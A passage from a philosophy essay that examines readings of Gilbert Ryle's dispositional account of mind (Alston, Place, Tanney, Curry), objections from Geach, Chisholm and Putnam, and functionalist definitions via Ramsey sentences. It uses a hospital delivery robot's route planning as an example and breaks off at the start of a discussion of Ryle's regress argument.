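In *Dispositions and Occurrences*, the American philosopher William Alston (1971) gives a precise version of the idea. He calls a statement "purely dispositional" if it means the same as one or more conditionals, each of which mentions a situation and the person's reaction to it. For example, the statement that a man believes his boss is coming to dinner might mean, in part, that he will buy Scotch if he wants to please his boss, knows that his boss likes it, and knows that he has none himself. According to Alston, Ryle apparently regarded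 statements about beliefs, abilities and traits of character as purely dispositional. The best evidence is a sentence Alston quotes, in which Ryle says that to have a dispositional property "is not to be in a particular state" but to be bound or liable to get into one when some condition is met.

The British philosopher and psychologist Ullin Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, also counts Ryle as a behaviourist, though of an unusual kind. American psychologists' behaviourism was a view about how to do objective research, whereas Place takes Ryle's to be a view about language, on which everyday psychological words exist mainly so that people can talk about and explain what others publicly say and do.

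Ryle could analyse beliefs in this way without being a logical behaviourist because conditionals like the one about the Scotch contain mental words such as "wants" and "knows". Place reports that the British philosopher Peter Geach used this as an objection in 1957. Ryle had written that a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the shed and keeps his coat handy. Geach pointed out that this depends on what the gardener wants. A disgruntled gardener might want the plants to die. Samuel Johnson once did penance in the marketplace at Uttoxeter, and if he expected a shower, he may have shown it by standing there bareheaded until it came.

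Place replies that physics has similar cases. Nobody can work out the current in a wire from the voltage alone or from the resistance alone, but this is no reason to deny that voltage and resistance are dispositions. His reply is a good defence of the claim that beliefs are dispositions, but it doesn't help the logical behaviourist, who has to describe those dispositions without mental words. Geach's examples suggest that nobody can do this.

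### Tanney's reading

The philosopher Julia Tanney, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ryle, rejects the behaviourist reading because she thinks he was not trying to define mental words. He thought that most expressions change meaning from one context to another, and that a paraphrase that fits one context will also change meaning when someone uses it in another. If so, no fixed set of conditionals could give the meaning of "believes".

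Tanney also applies Ryle's remarks about causes much more widely. Few philosophers now accept Descartes's immaterial mind, but many still think of mental processes as a special sort of causal process, perhaps like a computer's manipulation of symbols. In her commentary for the 2009 edition of Ryle's book, Tanney asks whether this is a modern version of the para-mechanical hypothesis, because philosophers still face Descartes's difficulty. They want to say that the mental is distinct from the physical, that mental events have physical effects, and that physics can in principle give a complete causal explanation of every event. Any two of these claims seem to rule out the third, but someone who never took mental words to name causes would not have to choose among them.

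Ryle's chapter on the will contains some of the best evidence for this reading. A gunsmith can explain how squeezing a trigger makes the pin strike the detonator by describing springs and levers. People then ask how the mind makes the finger squeeze the trigger, as if there were earlier links in the same chain. Ryle replied that we should say simply that the man squeezed it, not that he did or underwent something else that caused the squeezing.

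This counts against mental acts that stand behind ordinary ones. It is less clear that it counts against brain processes, since a physiologist who traces the nerve impulses that reach the finger is not saying that the man performed them. Tanney's argument from the surviving difficulty has a similar weakness. The difficulty does suggest that philosophers should give up some assumption they have kept from Descartes, but it might be the assumption that mental and physical properties are distinct. A philosopher who thinks that beliefs are brain states can give that up and still treat beliefs as causes.

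### Abilities as real powers

Some of Ryle's language suggests that abilities are real features of people and that the conditionals only tell us about them. In his introduction, he said that everyday talk about minds uses "concepts of mental powers and operations". He said that when we describe someone's mind, we go beyond what we see and hear by considering the "powers and propensities" she exercises in acting. In his discussion of the word "can", he said that we learn something about a man's personal qualities when we hear that he can swim because he has learned how to and not forgotten.

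Alston supports part of this reading. He argues that Ryle often made claims about what mental states are, and not only about what words mean, for example that a skill is a disposition or a complex of dispositions.

In 1995, the philosopher C. B. Martin told Place about a discussion of dispositions he had had with Ryle in 1953. According to Martin, Ryle agreed with his Oxford colleague Henry Price, who had denied that every disposition must rest on some further, non-dispositional fact and thought that some mental dispositions might be ultimate. This agreement fits equally well with the view that abilities are real in their own right and the view that a conditional about a person can be true without anything in particular making it true. The report also relies on Martin's memory of what Ryle had said some forty years earlier.

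Ryle's criticism of older theories of mental faculties limits how far this reading can go. He objected that they treated dispositional words as the names of hidden agencies or causes, and compared this to the old error of treating "force" in physics as the name of something that does the pushing. So for Ryle, a power is at most a fact about what someone can do, and cannot be something that acts inside her.

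This reading is the most favorable of the three to the causal thesis, because a marksman who has the power to hit a target has the power to bring something about, although that power belongs to the marksman rather than to his disposition.

### Does a disposition need a present state?

If two pieces of iron look alike but only one is magnetised, a physicist will assume that they differ now in some way that explains why only that one attracts iron filings. Place reports Geach as saying that the physicist would be impatient with anyone who told her that certain conditionals are true of one piece but not the other, and that she need look no further.

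The Australian philosopher David Armstrong made a similar argument against Ryle in 1968. According to Place, Armstrong argued that dispositions cause their manifestations, and that a cause must exist before its effect and independently of it. A disposition must therefore be a present feature of its bearer, and cannot consist only in what would happen later. Armstrong took it to be a state of the bearer's inner structure, which for a mental disposition is a state of the brain.

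A Rylean can grant that there is such a structure but deny that it is any part of what "brittle" means. Glaziers could tell which panes were brittle long before anyone knew about molecules. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argues similarly in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* that someone can know everything worth knowing about bank balances without knowing how banks maintain them. Place defends Ryle in much the same way. He says that why glass in general is brittle is a question for scientists, and that Ryle was asking only what we mean when we call it brittle.

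This reply is better than saying, as Price did, that some dispositions may have nothing underlying them. Scientists regularly look for underlying differences and find them. Geach remarked that someone who sees no reason to expect such differences might as well put the scientists' success down to luck.

The better reply concerns only the meanings of words, so it doesn't defend everything Ryle claimed. He argued that since a skill is a disposition, it is not an occurrence. Alston points out that this step assumes that a state picked out by a purely dispositional word can't have other features, including ones that would make it an occurrence. An analysis of the word can't establish that. "The tenant of the top flat" describes a woman only by where she lives, but she may also be a surgeon. In the same way, "knows French" may describe a man only by what he would do, even if his knowing French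 is also a state of his brain. Ryle's analysis neither shows that it is a brain state nor rules this out.

### Place's compromise

Place kept Ryle's analysis of disposition statements but rejected his denial that dispositions are causes. He thought the denial rested on two false assumptions. The first was that only events can be causes. The second was that, because a disposition statement describes what would happen in certain conditions, it gives no information about how things are before those conditions arise.

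Place's own view relied on a counterfactual account of causation, in which one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. If the pane had been tougher, the stone would have bounced off, so the pane's brittleness was a cause of its breaking. No stone would break a window without a standing condition of the right sort. Place held that an effect always has several immediate causes, some of which are standing conditions, such as brittleness, while another is the event that triggers the effect.

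Place also disagreed with Armstrong, because he did not think that a disposition is the same thing as the structure underlying it. According to Curry's *Beliefs as inner causes* (2018), Place held that what people intentionally do depends on their beliefs, and that their beliefs depend on brain processes.

A defender of Ryle might object that Place's point is trivial. If "brittle" just means "would break when struck", then of course a pane that was not brittle would have survived the stone. Geach had similarly complained about Ryle, comparing him to the doctor in Molière's play who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power. Place answers that the doctor's explanation is empty because it is meant to explain why opium in general has this effect. If a guest falls asleep at dinner, it is informative to explain that he took opium and that opium makes people sleepy.

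That seems right, and it shows that a disposition can explain something. Whether that makes it a cause depends on what we require of a cause. Ryle and Place agree about the stone, the glass and what would have happened to a tougher pane, so part of their disagreement is over how to use the word "cause".

### Do ordinary people treat beliefs as inner causes?

Curry makes the disagreement more precise by distinguishing two ideas of causation, which he takes from the philosopher Ned Hall. An event *depends* on another if it would not have happened without it, and *produces* another if it brings it about, as the stone's impact brings about the breaking of the glass. Place's argument about the brittle pane appeals to dependence.

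Curry thinks Ryle readily accepted that what people do can depend on what they believe. For example, a girl confesses to her mother that she did something wrong, and would not have confessed without believing that her mother loved her unconditionally. On this reading, Ryle denied only that when ordinary people explain her confession by her belief, they think of the belief as a part of the mental machinery that produced the confession.

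Many philosophers and psychologists assume that people do think of beliefs in that way. They often cite the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued against Ryle in 1963 that reasons are causes. Curry reviewed the psychological research to see whether it supports their assumption.

Some of this research studies how children learn to attribute beliefs. In a false-belief test, a child who knows the truth about something has to take into account that another person is mistaken about it. Most children pass from about the age of four, and those who pass also tend to reason better about what would have happened if things had been different. Curry points out that we should expect this correlation whether children think that beliefs produce actions or only that actions depend on beliefs. He knows of no experiment in this field that set out to test which of these children think.

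Other studies ask how people explain behaviour:

- Bertram Malle and his colleagues compared people's judgments about whether a behaviour was intentional with their explanations of it. The more intentional they thought it was, the more likely they were to explain it by the agent's reasons, that is, by beliefs, desires or values. They also rated a behaviour as more intentional after hearing it explained by reasons than after hearing it explained by a mere inner cause. (A boy crying out because he felt a pain would be an example of a mere inner cause.)
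- Henry Wellman's group found that about 70 per cent of young children's "why" questions asked for explanations of actions. When preschool children gave explanations themselves, they explained nearly all intended actions by beliefs, desires and the like, and kept physical explanations almost entirely for movements with physical causes.
- Tania Lombrozo asked people to rate how far different agents had caused an outcome. In one comparison the outcome depended on two agents who had both acted intentionally, but only one of them had transmitted anything to it, as a push transmits motion. Participants gave the two agents very similar ratings. When the behaviour was accidental, they also took transmission into account.

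Curry concludes that nobody has provided evidence that ordinary people think of beliefs as producing behaviour, and that Ryle's account fits the findings with fewer assumptions. The first conclusion is more secure. Malle's and Wellman's results show that people distinguish reasons from pains and pushes, but reasons might still be a special kind of producing cause, as Malle himself believes. Lombrozo's experiment comes closest to a direct test, but her participants judged the connection between an agent and an outcome in the world, not the connection between an agent's belief and the agent's own movements.

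The review also leaves open what beliefs are, since they could be inner causes even if people never think of them that way. But Ryle was describing everyday concepts, so evidence about how people use them bears directly on whether he described them correctly.

Davidson argued that a person may have several reasons for doing something but act on only one of them. He thought that a reason could be the one acted on only if it was connected with what produced the action. In Curry's example, a student called Patrick believes that a bottled meal replacement is both delicious and filling, but today he walks to the fridge to fetch it because it is filling. Curry replies on Ryle's behalf that a full enough description of the action already includes which reason Patrick acted on. Patrick is walking hungrily and not gluttonously, so his walk is an exercise of the dispositions that make up his belief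 that the drink is filling, not his belief that it is delicious.

Davidson's supporters will ask what makes it true that Patrick walked to the fridge out of hunger and not greed. A Rylean can point to what Patrick would have done if the fridge had contained something else. If he would have gone just as readily for a tasteless but filling drink, and would have stayed on the sofa if the drink had been delicious but unsatisfying, then he went out of hunger. This works for most cases, but not for one in which Patrick was both hungry and greedy, either would have been enough to get him up, and only his hunger did. Davidson's supporters think such a case is possible, and that only a producing cause could make it true that hunger moved him. A Rylean has to say that if nothing Patrick would have done, said or felt would have differed depending on which reason moved him, there is no fact about which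 one did.

Davidson and Ryle were closer than this dispute suggests. Curry notes that Davidson also regarded beliefs as dispositions, and conceded that a disposition, since it is not an event, can't strictly speaking produce anything. In his view, an associated event, such as noticing or remembering something, produces the action. Ryle had already said that a man may pass the salt because he notices his neighbour looking for it. They disagreed about whether people who explain an action by a belief are indirectly referring to some such event, as Davidson thought.

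### Is the causal thesis Ryle's?

Ryle gives good support to the claim that a process belongs to a mental kind because of what it does, provided that "what it does" means what the person does and is ready to do. Even then, the claim isn't his whole view, since he also thought that some mental verbs apply only to someone who has learned something in the past, and others only to someone who has actually succeeded at something.

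Ryle gave some support to the claim that mental states bear on one another. His vain man plans for his own advancement, daydreams about his successes and avoids recalling his failures, so his vanity shows itself in other mental activities. Ryle also described states of mind as getting in one another's way. One sort of suspense, for example, is hope that fear interferes with. He compared such disturbances to eddies, which need two currents, or a current and a rock. No passage in the book sounds more causal, but he also said that when one motive is stronger than another, this simply means that the person tends to distribute his activities in a certain way.

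Ryle rejected the claim that mental states cause their effects, at least for dispositions. He accepted that events such as hearing a request cause people to act, and that actions depend on beliefs and motives. A philosopher who counts this dependence as causation, as Place did, can therefore call Ryle's dispositions causes, but that is a correction of Ryle's view.

None of these commentators provides a clear source for attributing the whole thesis to Ryle. Place accepts that Ryle denied that dispositions are causes, but thinks he was wrong to do so. Curry credits Ryle only with dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an insight "often attributed to Ryle", that the mental is "importantly related to behavioural output or ...". Someone could accept that without any view about causal powers or about what makes a process the kind it is.

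To get from Ryle to the thesis, a philosopher has to accept, with Place, that dispositions are causes. She also has to transfer the powers from the person to a process inside the person, and this change is easier to overlook. A marksman can hit a moving target, allow for the wind and teach a recruit to do the same. Some process in her brain can make her finger muscles contract, but it can't teach anyone. Her abilities no doubt depend on such processes, but it doesn't follow that any of them has those abilities, just as no single clerk in a bank has the bank's power to issue a loan. By Ryle's criteria, if a computer could plan, the planner would be the whole machine, not one of the computations running in it. A functionalist may still want to call an inner process "planning" because of what it contributes to the abilities of the whole, but she will need an argument that Ryle did not give.

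## Why define a mental process partly by its effects on other mental processes?

Ryle himself supplied part of the argument that functionalists need. In one of his examples, a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin skates warily and warns others. He also shudders, draws conclusions from the thinness of the ice and keeps imagining possible disasters. Ryle wrote that these all "hang together on a common propositional hook". He meant that anyone describing the shudders, the warnings or the inferences would have to use the phrase "thin ice".

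A skater's belief that the ice is thin, like the belief that the earth is round, shows itself partly in other mental activities, such as inferring and imagining. Ryle took this to be a fact about how we use the word "believe". Functionalists made it part of a theory of what a belief is. On that theory, the skater's belief is a state that typically causes these inferences and imaginings as well as the wary skating. The causal thesis extends the idea to processes such as planning.

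A robot that delivers medicines in a hospital can help test the claim. Its computer stores a map of the corridors and a goal, such as the pharmacy. A program called the route search uses the map and the goal to work out a route, and a motor controller turns the wheels so that the robot follows it. A functionalist who wants to know whether the route search is planning will ask how it affects the other parts and how they can affect it. Philosophers who tried to define beliefs by behaviour alone ran into problems, which is a reason not to rely only on watching where the robot goes.

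### One belief and two desires

Anna is having dinner with friends across town, and she believes the last train home leaves at ten. If she wants to sleep in her own bed, she will set off at half past nine. If she would rather have an excuse to stay the night, she will keep talking until after ten. She has the same belief in both cases but does opposite things.

We cannot tell what someone believes just from what she does, because different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same behaviour. If she sets off for the station at half past nine, she may believe that the train leaves at ten and want to catch it. Or she may believe that it left at a quarter past nine and want to be able to say truthfully that she went to the station and found it gone.

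So no belief has its own characteristic behaviour. Geach made this point against Ryle with his example of the disgruntled gardener. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm reached it in *Perceiving*, also published in 1957, while defending the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's thesis that psychological states are directed at objects that need not exist. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not sit in his tub unless there was a tub. Chisholm thought that nobody could describe such psychological states using only the language needed to describe physical things like tubs. He tested this on expecting something, the state that seemed easiest to describe that way.

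He tried out the following definition. To expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would fulfil, or that its failure to happen would disrupt. A psychologist might explain "fulfil" as reinforcement and "disrupt" as surprise or shock. Now suppose that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Chisholm found that the definition needs one repair after another:

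- Jones might meet his aunt and take her for somebody else, in which case the meeting would not fulfil his state. So the definition has to mention whom he *takes* her to be.
- He might be at the railway station but think he is at the bus terminal. Meeting his aunt there would surprise him, so the definition has to mention where he *believes* he is.
- He might not care much about his aunt, or might be busy with something he cares about more. Then he might not be disturbed if she failed to appear, so the definition has to mention what he *wants*.

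Each repair brings back the kind of word the definition was supposed to avoid. Chisholm made a similar complaint about the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who had suggested that a man believes something if he would act in ways that tend to satisfy his desires provided it is true. Some people have correctly believed that the water is deep at the base of Niagara Falls, wanted to survive going over, and gone over in a way that was unlikely to keep them alive. Presumably they were wrong about something else, so Braithwaite's definition would need to mention their other beliefs too.

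Chisholm thought that some mental words used of machines do not raise this difficulty. Someone who says that a cash register "knows that 7 and 5 are 12" means only that if you press the right keys, it will produce a slip marked "12". The delivery robot is harder to describe in this way. If its map shows that the east corridor is closed and its goal is the pharmacy beyond, the robot will go around. If its goal is to deliver a part to the workmen in the east corridor, the same map entry will help send it there. A statement of the form "if the map shows this, the wheels do that" is therefore correct only if it also mentions the goal.

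A Rylean can reply that Ryle never offered translations of mental statements into statements about behaviour, so showing that none can be given is no objection to him. He even mentioned desire in the passage about the ice, where he said that a person who knows it is thin "and also cares whether it is thin or thick" will tend to act in the ways he had listed. He also did not think that speakers rely on definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle thought that learning what an expression means is more like learning a piece of drill than like coming across a new object. A child can learn to use "believe" and "want" together.

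I find no fault in this reply as a defence of Ryle, but it will not satisfy anyone who wants to know what a belief is. Speaks reports a common complaint that behaviourists like Ryle only sketch analyses of mental states and never complete them.

His opponents still need to explain how "belief" and "desire" can each be defined partly in terms of the other without vicious circularity. Place's comparison with voltage and resistance suggests that this is possible, since physicists can easily say what both are.

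### Pain that nobody shows

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1968) argued in *Brains and Behaviour* that the meaning of "pain" does not guarantee any link with behaviour, not even that people in pain normally wince or cry out. He was therefore rejecting a view that a philosopher could still hold after giving up on translation.

Putnam began with the example of polio. After scientists discovered the polio virus, doctors said that some patients who had shown all the symptoms but did not carry the virus had never had polio. Putnam concluded that "polio" had always meant the disease that normally causes the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. He thought that pain, likewise, normally causes wincing and is therefore distinct from it.

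If pain causes pain behaviour, it might occur without that behaviour. Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves for years to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but they mention it only in pleasant, well-modulated voices, because they think it important not to show it. After millions of years, their children are born with this conviction, so nobody ever winces. Then one of them converts to our way of life and starts to wince and groan. He reports that his pains are no more intense than before. Putnam thought it absurd to suppose that the others can have pains only because this one man converted.

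In a more extreme version, the super-spartans won't even admit to having pains. One may think he will scream if this goes on for another minute, yet pretend not to know the word "pain". Putnam imagined scientists who could still detect the pain. They learn to decode ordinary people's brain waves into English sentences, and check that the sentences match what those people are thinking. If the same code turned the super-spartans' brain waves into coherent complaints, it would be hard to believe this was a coincidence. Putnam concluded that no statement about behaviour follows from "she is in pain" alone, not even one qualified by "normally". Pain produces behaviour only in combination with a person's beliefs, desires and ideals.

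A Rylean can again reply that Ryle offered no translation. Ryle also classed a twinge of pain as an occurrence, so he never claimed that it consisted in a tendency to wince. The super-spartans also have many dispositions in Ryle's broad sense. They have to make an effort not to scream, and they would scream if they changed their ideals. Owens (2014) defends a modern view with roots in Ryle, on which to have a mental state is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. A super-spartan in pain lacks some of our dispositions to act, but he still thinks and feels much as we do.

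This reply works only because it mentions the super-spartan's thoughts, feelings and efforts of will. Logical behaviourists could not use these to explain what pain is, but functionalists can. On their view, a super-spartan's pain still has much of its usual causal role, because it still causes dislike and a wish for relief. His ideals keep the dislike and the wish from affecting his face and voice as they usually would.

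Putnam also imagined a harder case, in which creatures feel pain only in a magnetic field that does them no detectable damage. If they became super-spartans, their pains would have neither the usual causes nor the usual outward effects. A functionalist could then recognise the pains only by their effects on the creatures' other mental states, and would have to deny that a state without even those effects was pain.

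### A machine with two states

A drinks machine is a standard illustration of how states can be defined by their relations to one another. The machine sells drinks for ten cents and takes five-cent and ten-cent coins. It has two internal states, and this table gives its complete behaviour:

| Present state | Someone inserts 5 cents | Someone inserts 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | No drink; the machine goes into State 2 | A drink; the machine stays in State 1 |
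| State 2 | A drink; the machine goes into State 1 | A drink and 5 cents change; the machine goes into State 1 |

A customer who inserts five cents will sometimes get a drink and sometimes get nothing, depending on the machine's state. We can learn all we need to know about State 2 from the table. A five-cent coin moves the machine from State 1 to State 2, and another five-cent coin then produces a drink and returns the machine to State 1. An engineer might describe State 2 as "five cents already paid", but we don't need that description to define it.

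The table doesn't specify what the machine is made of. One machine might go into State 2 when a lever drops, and another when a circuit stores a charge. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and say that the lever and the charge both *realise* State 2. Functionalists think that mental states are like this too. In class notes on a later paper by Putnam, Protevi (2016) contrasts two ways of identifying pain. One identifies it with the firing of certain nerve fibres, which would restrict pain to creatures with such fibres. The other identifies it by its place in a system that detects damage, starts avoidance and calls for help.

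A behaviourist could rightly say that a machine with only two states gives no reason to talk about inner states, since State 2 is just the condition in which it would give a drink for five cents, and State 1 the condition in which it would not. But suppose the manufacturer adds a third state, in which the machine gives customers exactly what it would in State 1, and makes it alternate between the two after each sale. The addition changes what causes what inside the machine. A behaviourist can't describe this difference, as a functionalist can, because no sequence of coins would reveal it.

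The drinks machine also differs from a person because it is in only one state at a time. Anna has her belief about the train and, at the same time, her desire to go home, and what she does depends on both. Functionalists therefore need a method that can handle several states acting together.

### Defining every term at once

Crane (1992) quotes a pair of definitions by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*. In simplified form, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing, and one's other beliefs, were true. Each definition seems right, but each uses the word that the other defines, so someone who understood neither word could not learn them from this pair.

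The American philosopher David Lewis showed how to get out of the circle. He used a device of the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, now known as a Ramsey sentence. It takes four steps:

1. Write down a theory of how mental states arise from what happens to a person, how they affect one another and how they lead to behaviour.
2. Replace every mental word in the theory with a letter, using the same letter each time for the same word.
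3. Put "there are states x, y, z and so on, such that" in front. The result is the Ramsey sentence.
4. Define each mental word by the place of its letter. If x replaced "belief", then a belief is whatever state stands in the relations that the sentence gives to x.

Suppose the theory is T(b, d, p), where b, d and p stand for belief, desire and pain, and T contains no other mental words. Its Ramsey sentence is ∃x∃y∃z T(x, y, z), where "∃x" means "there is an x". Pain is then the third state in the trio that satisfies T.

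The method avoids circularity because the finished sentence contains no mental words. It mentions only what happens to the body, what the body does, and which unnamed states cause which. The letters standing for those states depend on one another, like the unknowns in a pair of equations. The equation x + y = 10 isn't enough to find x, but adding x − y = 4 shows that x is 7 and y is 3. Lewis's illustration was a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder, and explains what each did to the victim and said to the others. He never says who they are, but the guests can work out who fits the story.

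In the aunt example, Chisholm could not define expecting on its own because he kept having to mention what Jones perceives, believes and wants. Lewis's method lets the theory use these words as often as needed, because the second step replaces them all with letters.

Armstrong had already given a simpler causal definition of a mental state, as a state of a person that is apt to produce a certain range of behaviour. He agreed with a view Ryle's opponents might have held, that a thought is something within a person that brings about speech in suitable circumstances. He and Lewis left it to science to discover what the inner states are, and expected them to be brain states, but their definitions don't require this. A Cartesian soul's states would also satisfy the definitions if they had the right causes and effects.

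Ryle denied that dispositions are causes, so he could not have accepted a theory of this kind as it stands. A Rylean could keep the method but rewrite the theory to describe what a person would do, think or feel in various circumstances, rather than what causes what. Owens would prefer something closer to this, because he thinks treating the mind as a causal system repeats Descartes's error.

### Planning in the delivery robot

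A small Ramsey sentence can give the role of planning in the robot. The letters m, g, s and c replace "map", "goal", "route search" and "motor controller", and p replaces "plan":

There are states m, g and p and processes s and c inside the robot, such that

- readings from the robot's scanner change m, which normally differs according to which corridors are open;
- typing a room number sets g, which normally differs from one room number to another;
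- a new g starts s, and so does any change in m that rules out the current p;
- s generates sequences of turns, rejects those that m and g rule out, and stores one of the others as p;
- p controls c, and c turns the wheels so that the robot makes the turns in p.

On this definition, planning is whatever process occupies the place of s, whether it runs on a silicon chip or in a nervous system.

An engineer can find out which of these links matter by using interventions, which means changing one part of the robot while holding the rest fixed. The results of these interventions vary.

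If she cuts the link from m to s, the search will produce sequences of turns without regard to the corridors. The robot may still arrive, as Ryle's drunken chess player may still make a good move, but only by luck. The search no longer counts as planning. Cutting the link from g to s has a similar effect, because the search then has no reason to keep one sequence rather than another. (If she leaves a fixed destination inside the search program, the search will still be planning, but that destination will have taken over the role of the goal.)

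Suppose instead that she cuts the link from the scanner to m. The robot will plan with an out-of-date map and will sometimes run into closed doors. People who use old maps are still planning, so the search seems to be planning too. The same is true if she stops the search from starting again when m changes. The robot will then plan once and stick to its plan, which is a fault in a planner but doesn't show that there was no planning.

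The link from p to c is harder to judge. When the engineer unplugs the motor for an afternoon, the search keeps producing routes that would guide the wheels if she plugged the motor back in. This is like a paralysed person planning a journey. But if p had never been able to affect a motor, a display or anything else, it would be hard to say what made it a plan.

She might also keep all these connections but replace the search with a stored list of one route for each room. On ordinary days the robot would make the same journeys. But nothing inside it would generate and reject possibilities, which Ryle's examples suggest is what planning involves, so the robot would only be following plans somebody else made.

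A Rylean may point out that most of these changes would show up in the robot's behavior. A nurse could close a corridor or type in a new room number and discover, without opening the case, that the map or the goal no longer made a difference. Knowledge of the inner links therefore adds something mainly when the motor is unplugged, because the robot then stands still whether the search is running or not. The nurse can infer that the robot is able to plan from what it would do with the motor plugged in, but to know whether it is planning now, she has to know whether the search is running.

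The interventions also show that the search does not have the relevant powers on its own. The same program could not guide a delivery if it were copied to an office computer without a map, a goal or anything to control. The causal thesis is more plausible if it is about what a process can do within the system it belongs to.

Chisholm would probably have objected to the claim that m "rules out" a sequence of turns. The sentence describes m as a state that normally varies with the corridors, but this does not explain what makes m a *map* of the hospital, or what makes it wrong when a door has closed unnoticed. Crane thinks this raises a real problem about mental causation. When a man in London thinks about Chicago, his thought represents Chicago, but it is hard to see how that relation to a distant city can affect what he does in London. A Ramsey sentence can describe how m affects s without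 solving this problem.

### What does the work in a mousetrap?

Some philosophers argue that functional properties have no effects of their own. A mousetrap is a device that takes in live mice and yields dead ones, and many different things can do that. In any particular mousetrap, the spring and the wood kill the mouse, and the fact that they make up a mousetrap does not seem to contribute anything further. Similarly, electrical events in the robot's chip control its motor, and the fact that those events are planning does not seem to have any additional effect on the wheels. If this is right, the causal thesis appears to define planning by effects that planning doesn't have.

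Lewis and Armstrong could answer that planning is the process that occupies the role, rather than the role itself. In the robot, this process is a series of events in a chip, and those events affect the motor. The drawback of this answer is that planning in the robot and planning in a human being are different processes that share only their role.

Crane instead replies that the objection needs a distinction in nature between functional properties and others, but that the distinction often depends on a theory's vocabulary. In the physics of Newton's *Principia*, potential energy is defined by what it does. Other formulations of the same physics take potential energy as basic and define gravitational force functionally. Nobody would conclude that potential energy has effects under one formulation but not under another. Crane also suggests that if being a mousetrap has no effects, perhaps there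 is no such property.

His example shows that a property can have effects even if it is defined functionally, but it doesn't show that planning is more like potential energy than like being a mousetrap. Lewis and Armstrong's answer may be enough for the causal thesis, because that thesis is about what makes a process planning. The process in the chip has the powers, and it is planning because it has them.

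### How much of the human network must a process share?

A person's planning affects more than her route. It can make her hopeful or anxious, and hunger can interrupt it. If every plan is too expensive, she may no longer want to go. The robot's search has no such effects and cannot lead the robot to give up its goal.

If the definition of planning included every connection in the human network, it would exclude the robot, but it would also exclude a person who never felt anxious about her plans and a child who could not yet work out what a journey cost. Lewis allowed for this by accepting states that come close enough to fitting the theory. That is sensible, but we still need to know which differences matter most, and we cannot tell by counting connections. Planning requires the link between the map and the search, but it can occur without the link to anxiety.

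One way to decide is to ask what each connection contributes to planning. The map, the goal and the comparison of possibilities help to explain how the robot gets to the right room when conditions change, but anxiety does not. The ability to give up a goal is a harder case, because people often plan partly to find out whether something is worth doing. It seems reasonable to say that the robot plans routes but does not plan its day. Engineers could add more connections one at a time, and there need not be a point at which the robot suddenly starts to plan in the full human sense.

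### How finely should the roles be described?

After deciding which states to include, a functionalist still has to decide how much detail to give about the connections between them. Suppose she describes planning only as a process that takes a destination and a current position and produces movement towards the destination. By this description, a lift plans whenever somebody presses a button. The robot's Ramsey sentence excludes the lift because it requires a process that generates several possibilities and rejects some of them.

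A definition of planning that includes too much detail can exclude genuine cases. People usually consider only a few routes, favour familiar ones and lose track of long ones when they are tired. If the role of planning included these habits, a robot that compared a thousand routes in a second would not be planning, and neither would a person with an exceptional memory. Crane notes that a functionalist need not know every clause of the Ramsey sentence in advance, because research may reveal more about mental states. But the functionalist must then decide which discoveries are about planning in general and which are only about how humans do it.

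In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the American philosopher Ned Block argues that functionalists face a dilemma. He accuses functionalism of "liberalism", or attributing mental states to things that lack them, and says that behaviourism has the same fault. If functionalists make their definitions stricter, he argues, they will deny mental states to creatures that have them. Functionalists had made this same complaint against philosophers who identified pain with a particular state of the human body.

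Pain illustrates the dilemma. Suppose the hospital robot detects damage with its bumper, backs away from whatever it has hit, and sounds an alarm to call a technician. Few people would believe that it is in pain. A functionalist could add more of what pain does in human beings, such as spoiling concentration and causing a wish for relief, but she would have to say how closely another creature must resemble us in these respects. She could not decide this by checking whether the creature succeeds at some task, because pain is not an attempt to do anything. With planning, she can at least ask which details help a planner reach its goal in varied conditions, and leave out the rest.

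## Does Ryle's regress argument count against computational explanations of thinking?

The delivery robot works out a route before its wheels turn. Many cognitive scientists explain what people do in a similar way, by unnoticed computations inside them. Ryle argued against a doctrine that sounds much like this, which he called the intellectualist legend. Kremer's *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context* quotes Ryle's statement of the doctrine, on which practical activities count as intelligent only because "internal acts of considering propositions" accompany them. The propositions are mainly rules about what to do, so a cook who makes a good omelette must first have gone over the rules for omelettes in his head.

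According to Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, Ryle thought the legend attracted philosophers because they took mathematics and natural science as the model of human achievement, and inferred that the ability to grasp truths is what makes something a mind. If that were right, people could act intelligently only when guided by truths they had grasped.

### The regress

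Ryle's argument against the legend goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an earlier act of consulting rules guided it.
2. Consulting rules is something people can do intelligently or stupidly. A cook may choose the wrong recipe or misread the right one.
3. Consulting rules makes a later act intelligent only if the consulting is itself intelligent.
4. So, by premise 1, the consulting needs an earlier act of consulting to guide it, which needs another, and so on without end.
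5. Nobody can complete an endless series of acts before doing something.
6. But people do act intelligently.
7. So premise 1 is false.

It follows that people perform some intelligent acts without first consulting rules. They may still often consult rules first, as a beginner does with a cookery book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* uses this point to explain Ryle's slogan that knowing how is logically prior to knowing that. By "knowing that" he meant considering instructions to guide one's actions, and by "knowing how" he meant being able to act intelligently without doing so.

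Ryle also thought that people could apply rules before anyone had stated them. He pointed out that there were "reasoners before Aristotle and strategists before Clausewitz". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought such rules summarized what competent people were already doing.

Ryle does not mention brains or computers in the argument. It applies to them only if what happens inside them counts as consulting rules in a sense that makes premises 2 and 3 true.

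### The little man and his library

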